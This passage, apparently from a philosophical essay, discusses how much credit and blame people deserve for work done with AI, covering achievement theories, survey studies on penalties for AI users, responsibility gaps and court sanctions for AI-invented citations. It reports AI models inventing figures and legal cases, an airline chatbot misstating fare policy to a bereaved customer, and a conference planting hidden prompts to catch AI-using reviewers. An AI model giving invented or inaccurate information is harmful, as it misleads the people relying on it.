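Nozick also had a reply that did not depend on desert. According to Grant Babcock, a former editor at Libertarianism.org, Nozick used Feinberg's distinction between desert and entitlement to move the whole discussion to entitlement. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) illustrates this with Smith, who was born stronger than Jones. Smith does not deserve his strength, but being strong does not violate Jones's rights, so Smith may keep what he fairly earns with it.

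Rawls agreed that people are entitled to what fair rules promise them. He and Nozick disagreed about what makes the rules fair, and Rawls allowed inequalities only if they also benefit the people who have least. Under either view, a client who agreed to pay Ana $4,000 generally owes her $4,000, even if she deserves more or less than that.

### Achievement as the basis

People often admire achievement, which is different from effort or usefulness. They admire a mountaineer even though nobody needed the mountain climbed, and they don't admire a man who spends a year counting grains of sand. Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as "a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product". The product can be a book, a cure or standing on a summit.

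On Bradford's account, achievement requires competence, so a person must know what they are doing and understand what they are making. This rules out flukes. Epoché's *How to Drive a Car* gives the example of a student who means to choose the wrong answer in a test but circles the right one by accident, and so has not achieved anything. An unlikely success can still be an achievement, as when a runner narrowly wins a race she could easily have lost.

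Difficulty is harder to define. Bradford equates it with how much intense effort a person expends. *On Being Difficult* (Von Kriegstein, 2019) argues that this captures something important but doesn't work as a full account. One problem is that a trained pianist who plays a very hard piece with ease makes little effort at the keyboard, yet it would be strange to say that she achieved less than a beginner who struggled through it. An alternative is to measure difficulty by how much effort other people would need for the same task.

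Whether the alternative favors Ana depends on whom we compare her with. Other analysts with AI would also need about four hours. Without AI they would need 40, but that difference shows how powerful the tool is and may not show how good she is.

### An easy masterpiece

A great work that took no effort is the hardest test for this view. Samuel Taylor Coleridge claimed that the lines of *Kubla Khan* came to him in a drug-induced sleep in 1797, "without any sensation or consciousness of effort", and that he wrote them down when he woke. Scholars doubt the story, partly because a surviving manuscript is worded differently from the published version. If it is true, the poem is still a masterpiece, but by Bradford's definition writing it was hardly an achievement, since the process was neither difficult nor fully under his control.

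One response is to count preparation as part of the effort. Coleridge had spent years reading and writing verse, and he had been reading about Kubla Khan's palace just before he fell asleep. Someone with no such training would probably have woken up with nothing worth writing down. Counting preparation lets an effort-based view give credit for many masterpieces that came easily, but not for one by a person who had never practised at all.

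The other response is to accept the result. Philosophers sometimes distinguish merit, which covers any admirable quality, from desert, which requires responsibility. A man can merit admiration for his good looks without having done anything to deserve it. Similarly, people can admire *Kubla Khan* and Coleridge's gift while admitting that he didn't do much that night. This seems the better answer because it lets us judge a work and its maker separately. A reader who finds Ana's report excellent is right about the report but has learned almost nothing about what Ana achieved.

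### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation creates an "achievement gap" at work. In their account, an achievement is greater if the result is more valuable, if the person did more to cause it and relied less on luck, if it took more time, effort or sacrifice, and if they took it on freely. Machines weaken most of these conditions by taking over the work that produces the result, reducing the effort and sacrifice it requires, and often leaving people with less valuable tasks, such as maintaining the machine or following its instructions.

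Danaher and Nyholm think people who direct machines lose less opportunity for achievement than people who follow their instructions. A warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by software has little room for achievement, whereas an engineer who designs a car and leaves the assembly to robots has plenty. Even people in charge can lose some of that opportunity when a system works out its own solutions. The programmers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, achieved something remarkable, but they did not find its winning moves. Ana is in a similar position if the model came up with the central argument of her report and she merely liked it.

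Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that the thesis is ambiguous. Its weak version is only that automation may cause achievement gaps. Ana could then face a gap in writing reports while other parts of her job stayed difficult.

Those parts could include choosing and judging. Film directors don't usually act, operate the camera or sew the costumes, but people still credit them with an achievement. They decide what the film should be, recognise a good take and know what to ask for when a take is bad. Ana might similarly know that the subsidy matters more than the weather, reject a fluent paragraph that confuses sales with installations, and notice that a forecast relies on an outdated figure.

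Whether this reply works depends on what Ana did. One test is to give a newcomer the same model and the same four hours. If the newcomer's report is just as good, Ana's judgment added little, however carefully she exercised it. If the newcomer accepts errors that Ana would have caught, the difference between the reports is her achievement, and it may be large. Since readers can't run this test, they will often give her too much credit or too little. As models improve, the newcomer will catch up on routine reports, so Ana will need harder questions for her judgment to keep making a difference.

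Danaher and Nyholm accept that finding an easier way to get a result can be an achievement. That applies more to the analyst who first works out how to get reliable market reports from a model than to colleagues who copy the method. Danaher and Nyholm also suggest that people could take more pride in what their team achieves, or look for achievement outside paid work. Ana could use the 36 hours she has saved to learn the cello, provided her employer doesn't fill them with more reports.

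### Changing the facts about Ana and Ben

In the starting case, Ben works without AI for unknown reasons. The table shows who deserves more under each basis and how three new facts affect the answer. "Per week" assumes that both analysts work 40 hours and Ana can find enough clients for ten reports.

| Basis | Starting case | Ana trained for years to use AI | Ben refused AI on principle | Only Ana could afford AI |
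|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Ben | Depends on how many reports share the cost of training | Ben, if his principle justifies the extra hours | Ben, more clearly |
| Contribution per report | Equal, if Ana gets credit for what the model added | Equal, with a better claim to that credit | Equal | Equal |
| Contribution per week | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana, but money explains much of her lead |
| Achievement | Ben, unless Ana's judging was hard | Much closer, and possibly Ana | Ben, perhaps by more | Ben, unless Ana's judging was hard |

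Suppose Ana spent 2,000 hours learning to direct and check AI models, and Ben did no comparable extra training. If we spread those hours over her reports and add the four she spends on each, she puts more effort into each report than Ben, who spends 40 hours, only if she writes no more than 55. This makes effort an awkward basis for desert, because what she deserves for today's report would depend on how many she writes later, and most philosophers think desert depends only on the past and present. Achievement accounts for the training better. We admire a professional marathon runner more than an amateur because of the years of preparation, even though the professional may suffer less during the race. But if newcomers get equally good reports from the model, Ana's 2,000 hours were mostly fruitless, like the student's nights in the library.

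The second change is that Ben could have used AI but refused. He works the same hours, but 36 of them are now by choice. People can't generally earn more by making a job harder for no reason, and a client wouldn't accept a higher bill because Ben typed the report with one finger. But Ben might object to AI companies using writers' work without paying them, in which case he deserves some respect for working longer to act on his beliefs. That respect doesn't have to include a higher fee, and the client may not share his belief. If the client wanted a report that hadn't passed through an outside company's model, his refusal would also add to his contribution.

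Judging people by achievement gives more weight to difficulty they choose. In 1978 Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler climbed Everest without bottled oxygen, although climbers had been using it successfully for 25 years, and other mountaineers admired them for that. A magazine that only wanted a photograph from the summit would have had no reason to pay them more. Likewise, Ben can deserve more admiration than Ana for writing his report without deserving more money.

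In the last case Ben wanted to use AI but couldn't pay for it. His extra hours are no longer a choice, so he has a stronger claim to sympathy, and perhaps to compensation. On the contribution view, the two reports are still equal. But over a week Ana delivers ten reports to Ben's one, and it would be odd to say that she deserves ten times his income because she could afford a subscription. Miller's exception seems to apply, because luck in their circumstances has clearly and directly affected how the two compare.

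Nozick's reply to Rawls shows that Ana can deserve praise and a fee for good work done with an advantage she didn't deserve, but not that she deserves more than Ben. Philosophers such as Shelly Kagan distinguish what a person deserves considered alone from what they deserve compared with others, and unequal access to a tool mainly affects the comparison.

Unequal access is also easier to correct than unequal talent. Rawls noted that when a society gives more people a good education, educated workers earn a smaller premium because there are more of them. Cheaper AI would reduce the advantage of having it in much the same way. Nobody can give Ben a quicker mind, but his employer could buy him a subscription, and any remaining difference between his reports and Ana's would then be due more to the two of them and less to their tools.

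## Why AI users may be blamed in full but praised in part

If a client admires Ana's report, she may have to admit that a model wrote most of it. If the client finds that it gives the size of a market as ten times its real value, she can't pass the blame to the model, because she chose to send the report. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that this difference is justified. Danaher and Nyholm, who described the achievement gap, are among the authors. The argument runs as follows:

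1. To deserve credit for a good result, a person must put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice.
2. To deserve blame for a bad result, a person need only bring it about intentionally, recklessly or negligently.
3. Generative AI lets people get good results with little effort, talent or sacrifice.
4. People who use it can still be reckless or negligent.
5. So AI makes credit harder to earn and leaves blame as easy to incur.

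A student who hands in an exam paper written by ChatGPT deserves little credit for it. But someone who carelessly publishes a damaging falsehood that ChatGPT wrote deserves blame, however little work it took, because people can be blamed for recklessness or negligence. People are reckless when they knowingly take an unjustified risk, and negligent when they fail to take the care that a reasonable person would.

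Danaher's 2023 post about the paper on his blog, *Philosophical Disquisitions*, quotes its claim that AI "elevates the bar for earning credit". The phrase is slightly misleading, because the requirement in the first step is the same for Ben and Ana. AI only makes it easier to produce a good report without meeting that requirement. The argument therefore applies the same rule to everyone, which makes it harder to dismiss as prejudice against AI users.

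### Does credit need effort?

The first step requires at least one of effort, talent or sacrifice. The student with the ChatGPT paper supplied none. Ana saved effort too, but she may have shown considerable talent in directing and checking the model, so the argument does not show that she deserves little credit.

It is also doubtful that credit always requires talent, effort or sacrifice. A passer-by who sees smoke and phones the fire brigade uses no talent and hardly any effort, yet deserves some credit for helping to save the house. If the phone call counts as a small sacrifice, almost anything would. The first step is better read as a claim about skilled work, where people deserve more credit the more they had to put in.

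Long before AI, philosophers disagreed about whether difficulty makes an act more praiseworthy. Immanuel Kant thought that when a man who has lost all sympathy for others helps them out of duty, his help has a moral worth that a naturally kind man's help lacks. Aristotle thought that generous people enjoy giving, so someone who finds it painful is not yet generous. In her 1978 essay *Virtues and Vices*, Philippa Foot suggested that each view is right about a different kind of difficulty. Poverty makes it harder not to steal, so a poor person who stays honest deserves more praise. Someone who has to fight the urge to steal every unattended purse also finds honesty hard, but only because they are less honest to begin with.

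Foot was writing about virtue, but her distinction also applies to skill. Ben's report was hard to write because anyone would need a long time to collect the figures and compose the text by hand. If it had taken him 40 hours because he kept losing his notes, he would deserve no praise for the extra hours. AI removes the difficulty that comes from the task, so Ana deserves less praise than Ben for the drafting, though judging the drafts may still have been hard.

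Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, gives an account of authorship that doesn't depend on effort, adapting the idea of meaningful human control, which became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. In its standard form, the idea requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and an identifiable person to understand the system and their own role in what it does. Cao points out that someone can enter many prompts and still only choose among the options a system offers, while someone else can leave nearly all the execution to the system and still decide the theme, standards and direction of the work.

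Cao sets four conditions. A creator's reasons must be able to form and change during the work, the creator must evaluate those changes, the changes must affect how the work develops, and the creator must be able to reject the system's default direction and set another. Suppose Ana first thinks a warm winter reduced heat pump sales. The model's draft attributes the drop to the end of a subsidy, so she compares the dates, changes her mind and has the report restructured. She then rejects the next draft because it confuses sales with installations. She meets all four conditions. If she had regenerated the draft ten times and kept the smoothest version, she would probably have met none.

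This explains why Ana's judgment can earn credit that her hours do not. Cao presents the conditions as necessary but not sufficient for authorship, and they don't measure how much credit someone deserves. A poor analyst could shape a report from beginning to end and make it worse. The test is also hard for anyone else to apply. Cao turns it into questions for creators to ask themselves, such as which outputs they would reject however impressive they looked, so Ana's client would have to trust her answers.

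### Does blame stay the same?

Carelessness is widely accepted as enough for blame in both law and ordinary morality. But how much care is reasonable depends on the tool. In 2023, Porsdam Mann and colleagues thought that people should check all model output before using it and should not yet rely on it for important decisions. At that time, anyone who published a model's figures unchecked was taking a larger risk than someone who copied figures from a standard reference book.

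If models become more accurate than most analysts at estimating market size, it could be reasonable to rely on them with less checking. Ben might then look careless for not comparing his figures with a model's. The standard of reasonable care would be the same, but Ana would have to do less to meet it, and Ben more.

Ana is also not to blame for an error that any competent analyst would have missed, though she is still accountable for it. When people say that AI users carry the full blame, they sometimes mean only that users are accountable, which doesn't imply that they did anything wrong.

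### Is the asymmetry unfair?

Cao writes that AI users risk "losing on both sides", since they take full responsibility but share the credit with the system. Much ordinary work is similar. A proofreader, for example, gets little praise for a clean page but complaints about a misprint. For the parts of the report that the model drafted, Ana's position has moved from the writer's towards the proofreader's.

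The asymmetry is fair for careless users. Suppose Ana had skimmed the draft for a minute and sent it. She would have done little to make it right, so she would deserve little credit if it turned out to be right and blame if it turned out to be wrong.

The asymmetry should be much smaller for careful users. If Ana deserves blame for missing an error because she could and should have caught it, she deserves credit for the errors she did catch. But the client sees the one wrong figure that got through and not the five she corrected, so another analyst who checked nothing and was lucky looks as good as she does. The asymmetry comes mostly from what the client can observe, and the principle that Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend does not require it.

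### Credit and blame in four countries

In a follow-up, *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, with samples that matched each country's population by age and gender. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin either wrote the post without AI, using information from the internet, generated it with an ordinary language model, or generated it with a personalised model further trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post either helped many people or was full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated the credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

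The table gives the average differences in points. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant. A programming error spoiled the ratings from Singapore for the version without AI.

| Country | Credit: ordinary model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised model compared with ordinary model | Blame: ordinary model compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −25 | +18 | +5* |
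| United Kingdom | −19 | +14 | +11 |
| China | −12 | +5* | −3* |
| Singapore | No data | +18 | No data |

The losses of credit are large, at 0.96 standard deviations in the United States, 0.74 in the United Kingdom and 0.59 in China. Using the ordinary model did not significantly reduce blame in any of the three countries, and British participants blamed Robin more when Robin used AI. These results fit the argument, although the increase in blame in Britain goes beyond it.

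Participants also gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one in every version of the story. This is weaker evidence that AI causes an asymmetry, because it was also true when Robin didn't use AI. Earp and colleagues add that they collected the two ratings on different scales, which makes a direct comparison questionable. It is safer to compare how much each rating changed when Robin used AI.

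A personalised model restored most of the lost credit in the United States and Britain, to a level statistically indistinguishable from writing without AI. Robin had done no extra work on the post itself, but a Singaporean participant explained that the model was based on "Robin's own work". People therefore seem to count earlier work, much as one can count Coleridge's years of reading towards *Kubla Khan*. Earp and colleagues could not tell whether participants were rewarding Robin's past effort or the originality of Robin's ideas. Participants may also have overlooked that a personalised model still draws on the vast amount of other people's text it was first trained on.

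We can learn little about careful users from the survey, because Robin skimmed the post in every version. A participant could reasonably blame Robin for skimming alone. Earp and colleagues collected the answers between July and September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and attitudes may have changed since.

*Can ChatGPT be an author?* (Formosa, Bankins and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 602 people about help with creative writing. According to Cao's summary, the more help a writer had, the less participants saw the writer as an author and as responsible, and this did not depend entirely on whether the helper was human. If responsibility falls along with credit, the asymmetry between credit and blame is weaker than Porsdam Mann and colleagues think. But responsibility for how a story turned out is different from blame for harm. Someone could think that Robin had little to do with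 the wording of a post and still blame Robin for publishing lies.

### Which kinds of help cost the user credit

In the original effort heuristic experiments, Kruger and colleagues told some participants that a poem had taken 4 hours to write and others that it had taken 18. For a suit of armour, they also varied the clarity of the photograph, and the stated hours affected ratings more when the photograph was poor. By analogy, a client who can't check a forecast would probably care more about how long it took than one who can. This is only a plausible guess, because Ziano and colleagues could replicate only part of the original findings.

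Research on AI-assisted work suggests that people consider originality and control as well as quantity. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, draws this conclusion from earlier work. The most detailed evidence comes from *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025), which surveyed 155 workers at a large technology company. Each participant imagined writing something at work with a partner, who was a colleague for 78 of them and an AI system for 77. They rated how to share the authorship in a range of situations, on a scale from −3 (the participant was the sole author) to +3 (the partner was the sole author).

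Participants gave the partner more credit for contributing content (an average score of −1.03) than for improving the form (−1.94). They gave the system no credit for correcting a user's spelling, but considered it a secondary author if it added new ideas and an equal author if it turned the user's notes into finished prose. By these standards, Ana would lose little credit if the model had only tidied her paragraphs, but a good deal if it had found the argument about the subsidy.

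Participants gave the AI system less credit than a colleague for nearly every kind of contribution. When the partner wrote half the text, on average they treated a colleague as an equal author and the AI as a secondary one. When the partner wrote all of it, they treated the colleague as the sole author, with an average score of 2.70, but gave the AI 2.05. So people who had only asked for a text still kept some of the credit for it. The request seemed to matter, because the AI's score rose to 2.48 when it wrote the whole text without being asked.

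These results favour the AI user, but they call for caution. The survey addressed participants as the writer, which He and colleagues think may have led them to favour themselves. Nearly a third of the participants worked on generative AI in some way. The scale also treated credit as a fixed amount, so participants could give the partner more only by giving the writer less. A conductor doesn't deserve less praise because the orchestra played well, and it isn't obvious that Ana deserves less whenever the model does more.

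### Lower ratings, trust and pay

People are harsher when they judge someone else. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to think less of their competence and motivation if they used AI at work, and they were right. One experiment, which had 1,215 participants according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, compared employees who got help from AI, other help or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than either of the other groups. The researchers' 2024 poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, describes a hiring task where good choices earned money. In that task, people who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

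In these experiments, help from AI hurt a worker's reputation more than help from a colleague did, although both save effort. So a dislike of saved effort can't be the whole explanation. Observers may assume that workers still take part in the thinking when they ask a colleague but not when they ask a model.

In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review the same piece of code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

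Blame also depends on the kind of task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, who found that people criticised AI use far less for technical jobs, such as writing code or organising schedules, than for social ones. Everett thinks this is because handing a social task to AI suggests that the person cares less about what the task represents. A letter of condolence, for example, is valuable partly because someone took the trouble to write it. Ana's client wants a forecast, so Everett's explanation gives the client no reason to mind the use of AI.

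Trust also falls when people disclose that they used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested this for tasks including communication, analytics and art, and for people including supervisors and professors. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people tended to trust someone less after that person disclosed AI use, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it still fell.

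Using AI can also lower a worker's pay. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reported this in 11 studies with 3,846 participants, both in imaginary cases and when participants set real bonuses for gig workers. In one study, by contrast, help from another person raised a worker's pay. By March 2026, the team had extended the work to 13 studies and 4,956 people in *The AI Penalty*, with the same result. Participants cut pay because they thought AI users had made less effort and had less "agency", meaning that the main idea had come from somewhere else. Workers who kept control of the creative core of the task avoided most of the cut.

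*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants gave up their own money to reduce the earnings of others who had used a language model for a task. This is stronger evidence of disapproval than a low rating, because the participants who punished others lost money and had nothing to gain.

These 2026 studies confirm the penalty. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) suggests that the penalty may change as AI becomes standard at work, because colleagues will learn less from knowing who uses it. It found that people also react to how well a colleague performs with AI, and that their reaction depends on how closely their jobs are connected. That would shift some of the judgment from Ana's methods to her results, though her colleagues might not be pleased about them.

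### What people think and what AI users deserve

Experiments can show what people think AI users deserve, but people can be wrong. Participants who cut a worker's pay because she put in less effort applied a principle that some philosophers defend. Someone who believes pay should follow contribution can agree that the experiments were well designed and still conclude that the participants made a mistake.

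Other judgments rest on inferences that may be sound. Good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's ability if AI helped to write it, so Acar and colleagues' reviewers may have been reasonable to lower their ratings a little. But that doesn't explain why they lowered women's ratings more than men's for the same code. They may have assumed that men used AI to save time and women used it because they needed help. An assumption about a group gives no reason to think that a particular woman deserves less.

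Ratings also depended on who gave them. In the hiring task on Reif and colleagues' poster, evaluators who didn't use AI hired AI users less often, and Schilke and Reimann found a smaller loss of trust among people who liked technology. What Ana deserves for a given report shouldn't depend on her reader's habits. One of the two groups must be less reliable, but the experiments don't show which. People who use AI know better how much skill it takes, but they also have a motive to excuse it.

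Many of the participants knew too little to judge Ana fairly. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers behind the pay studies, told The Next Web (*Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, 2026) that managers who learn that someone used AI, but not how, seem to assume that it reduced the person's agency. That assumption would be wrong if Ana checked the dates and rejected a draft, but right if she kept the smoothest of ten versions. The penalty therefore seems to rest partly on a guess about what the user did, and evidence could correct that guess.

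### Why people hide their AI use

The Next Web article describes an IT developer in India, Deepak, who openly credited his coding tools. His managers began to assume that all his good work was the machine's, and he thinks this delayed a promotion. "The praise goes to AI," he said, "but going through its content is our responsibility." Another worker, Aubrey, spent more than a year on a manufacturing project, but her manager told senior leaders that she had built it in a minute with AI. The remark later counted against her in her annual review. Both are workers' accounts of their own careers, but they match the experiments.

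A worker in this position has a reason to say nothing about using AI, though Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when a third party exposes someone's AI use than when the person admits it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting AI use lowers a client's trust in Ana by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 15. If she hides it and has a one in ten chance of exposure, she loses 1.5 points on average. She loses less trust on average by hiding it until the chance of exposure passes two thirds. That chance is often low, because readers can't reliably tell from a finished report how someone made it.

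People seem to act on this incentive to hide AI use while disapproving of hiding it. Research by Draxler and colleagues, as described by He and colleagues, found an "AI ghostwriter effect" in which participants were less likely to declare help from an AI than help from a person, even though they did not think they had authored the AI's text. In the same research, 43.3% of participants in one study and 61.5% in another thought that people should have to disclose AI use. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026) cites a survey in which employees' main worries about using AI included seeming lazy.

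Hiding AI use also hurts people who don't use AI. Economists have long argued that when sellers of the best products can prove their quality, buyers will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, so nearly everyone ends up telling the truth. But Ben, who wants to tell his clients that he used no AI, can't easily prove it, and a dishonest rival can make the same claim. As more people hide their AI use, clients have less reason to believe either of them.

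Requiring people to disclose AI use does not remove the incentive to hide it, because disclosure reduces trust in them even when a rule requires it. The requirement can also discourage people from using AI where it helps. Thomas Prommer, an engineering executive at Adidas, told The Next Web that his engineers stopped using AI altogether when attribution became mandatory, because they didn't want their best contributions "footnoted". In the *Barriers to AI Adoption* experiment, workers relied less on an AI's advice when an HR manager could see how much they used it, which makes their work worse if the advice is good.

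More detailed disclosure should help, since workers who kept the creative core of a task recovered most of the lost pay. Ana could tell her client that the model drafted the text, and that she chose the question, verified the dates and corrected five figures. But a dishonest analyst could make the same claims, so the client has to trust her or ask her to defend the report. Employers can also agree in the contract not to cut pay for AI use, which Kim and colleagues found reduces the penalty. Prommer had more success when he credited engineers for the outcome and ignored the tool. That removes most of the reason to hide AI use, but a careful engineer and a lucky one get the same credit until one of their programs fails.

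## Who answers for errors in AI-assisted work

When a program fails, or a client finds that Ana's report lists a market at ten times its real size, someone has to explain the error, correct it and perhaps pay for it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that if the work involved a machine that learns, there may be nobody it is fair to blame. He called this the responsibility gap.

### The responsibility gap

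Matthias started from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, meaning that they know how it will behave and can make it behave differently. An engineer who writes a machine's rules by hand has that control, so she is responsible if the rules are wrong. A learning machine works out its own rules from data and may keep changing them after it is sold. One of his examples was a lift that learns from its passengers' habits and one day leaves someone stuck on an upper floor. Neither the programmer nor the building's manager could have predicted that. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept some harm for which nobody is responsible.

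This works less well for Ana than for the lift. She couldn't have predicted that the model would multiply this figure by ten, but she knew that models sometimes invent figures. Someone who lets a fierce dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. Ana could also have looked the figure up. The gap remains only when everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway. That can happen without AI too, as when a drug has a side effect too rare for any trial to detect.

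Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap. Holding people responsible includes demanding an explanation, expecting repairs and imposing a penalty, and some of these may make sense when others don't. So Ana can be accountable for an error without being to blame for it. That seems right, but Matthias asked a narrower question, and a client who gets an explanation and a refund may still have nobody to blame.

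In 2022, Peter Königs asked exactly when a responsibility gap arises and why it would matter. If nobody is to blame because everyone took reasonable care, there was no carelessness to discourage, which answers the obvious worry that people will take less care if nobody gets the blame. Victims usually need money more than someone to blame, and the law can make a company pay without proof that it did anything wrong. A gap would do harm if firms could create one on purpose by using systems that nobody understands, but it is fair to blame a firm for choosing such a system, because it controlled that choice.

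### The nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described the opposite mistake of blaming someone who had very little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane. Public discussion focused more on their errors than on the automation that had left them out of practice.

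In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classed her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since the investigators concluded that she had been watching a television show on her phone, but it is hard for anyone to stay alert for hours while a machine drives.

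Ana would be in the same position if her employer gave her a hundred pages of model output and five minutes to approve them. A fair demand would leave her enough time and information to catch the error, and the authority to hold the report back. Asking her to spend an hour checking one report probably meets that standard. AI users are particularly at risk of unfair blame, since they already tend to get less credit for good results but no less blame for bad ones.

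### Judgments that nobody owns

In the Arizona crash it was at least clear who had done what. Imteyaz and colleagues use the term "contribution dissolution" for work where this is unclear because an AI agent stepped in while people were still forming their ideas. One of their examples is an agent that reconciles two colleagues' positions in a single text. Suppose Ana thinks heat pump sales fell because the subsidy ended, and Ben blames the warm winter. An agent merges their notes into the claim that the end of the subsidy mattered only in warm regions. Neither of them believed that, and if it turns out to be wrong, neither can explain it.

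Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls such a claim an "unowned judgment", one that AI helped to shape and that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind. Ye's main example is peer review, where a reviewer may submit objections that a model wrote and that the reviewer could not defend. In 2026 ICML, a machine learning conference, used hidden prompts to find reviewers who had broken its ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye objects that detecting a model's text doesn't reveal which judgments the reviewer handed over to it, and that using AI to polish the wording of an independent assessment isn't worrying.

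Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", where an institution lists the decisions that someone must be able to explain, endorse and correct, such as a reviewer's final recommendation or a newspaper's account of the facts. On this view, Ana owns the claim about the subsidy even though the model suggested it, because she compared the dates and can defend it. Nobody seems to have tested the proposal, and an articulate person could defend a bad claim. But an institution using checkpoints would know who owns a decision before anything goes wrong, and it couldn't work that out afterwards from a log of prompts.

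### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers had a duty like this long before AI, because judges rely on them to describe the law accurately. The leading English ruling on AI is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister representing a homeless man against a London council cited five judgments that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor whose client was suing a Qatari bank for about £89 million relied on the client's research and filed a statement with 45 citations, 18 of them to invented cases.

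Victoria Sharp, the senior judge, held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before relying on them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. Sharp compared this to answering for a trainee's work. Under such a rule, it doesn't matter whether the lawyer could have predicted which case a model would invent.

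Carelessness alone is not enough for contempt of court, which can bring two years in prison. The lawyer must have known the material was false or not honestly believed it. *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (New Law Journal, 2025) reports that the judges started no contempt proceedings but referred the lawyers to their regulators. They also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that courts would ask in future whether they had taken practical steps to prevent misuse. That should make it harder for a firm to put all the blame on its most junior member.

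American judges reached a similar position without a new rule. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered making lawyers certify that they had used no AI or had a person check its text. It dropped the idea, partly because commenters pointed out that lawyers already had to submit accurate information. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the court's judges fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. They wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more open about how the errors happened.

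A month later, in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in two Tennessee lawyers' filings across three appeals. The court ordered each lawyer to pay $15,000, and both together to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. The lawyers had refused to say whether they had used AI, and LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the judges never found that they had. This made no difference, because the offence is filing citations that the lawyer has not read. The amount is not typical, since both lawyers had earlier findings of dishonesty against them and had accused the court of conspiring to harass them.

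Other penalties have been larger. An Ontario lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the provincial regulator, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026), which quotes an expert calling it the highest such sum in Canada. Some judges also allow for how much control a lawyer had. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers had broken the professional rules but only two had to pay $3,000. The judge evidently thought the third less to blame, as he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

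Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. These people have no law licence to lose and often cannot afford a lawyer.

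New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Part of the fall may disappear, because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported his total as 690 in mid-December 2025, but subtracting the 2026 cases from his current total leaves 944 from before 2026. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline. The Sixth Circuit judges raised their fines because smaller ones "have plainly been inadequate", but there is little evidence yet on whether larger fines work.

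### Errors by firms

Customers rarely know which of a company's employees or programs made a mistake. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot suggested that he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow that, and the airline refused to give him the reduction.

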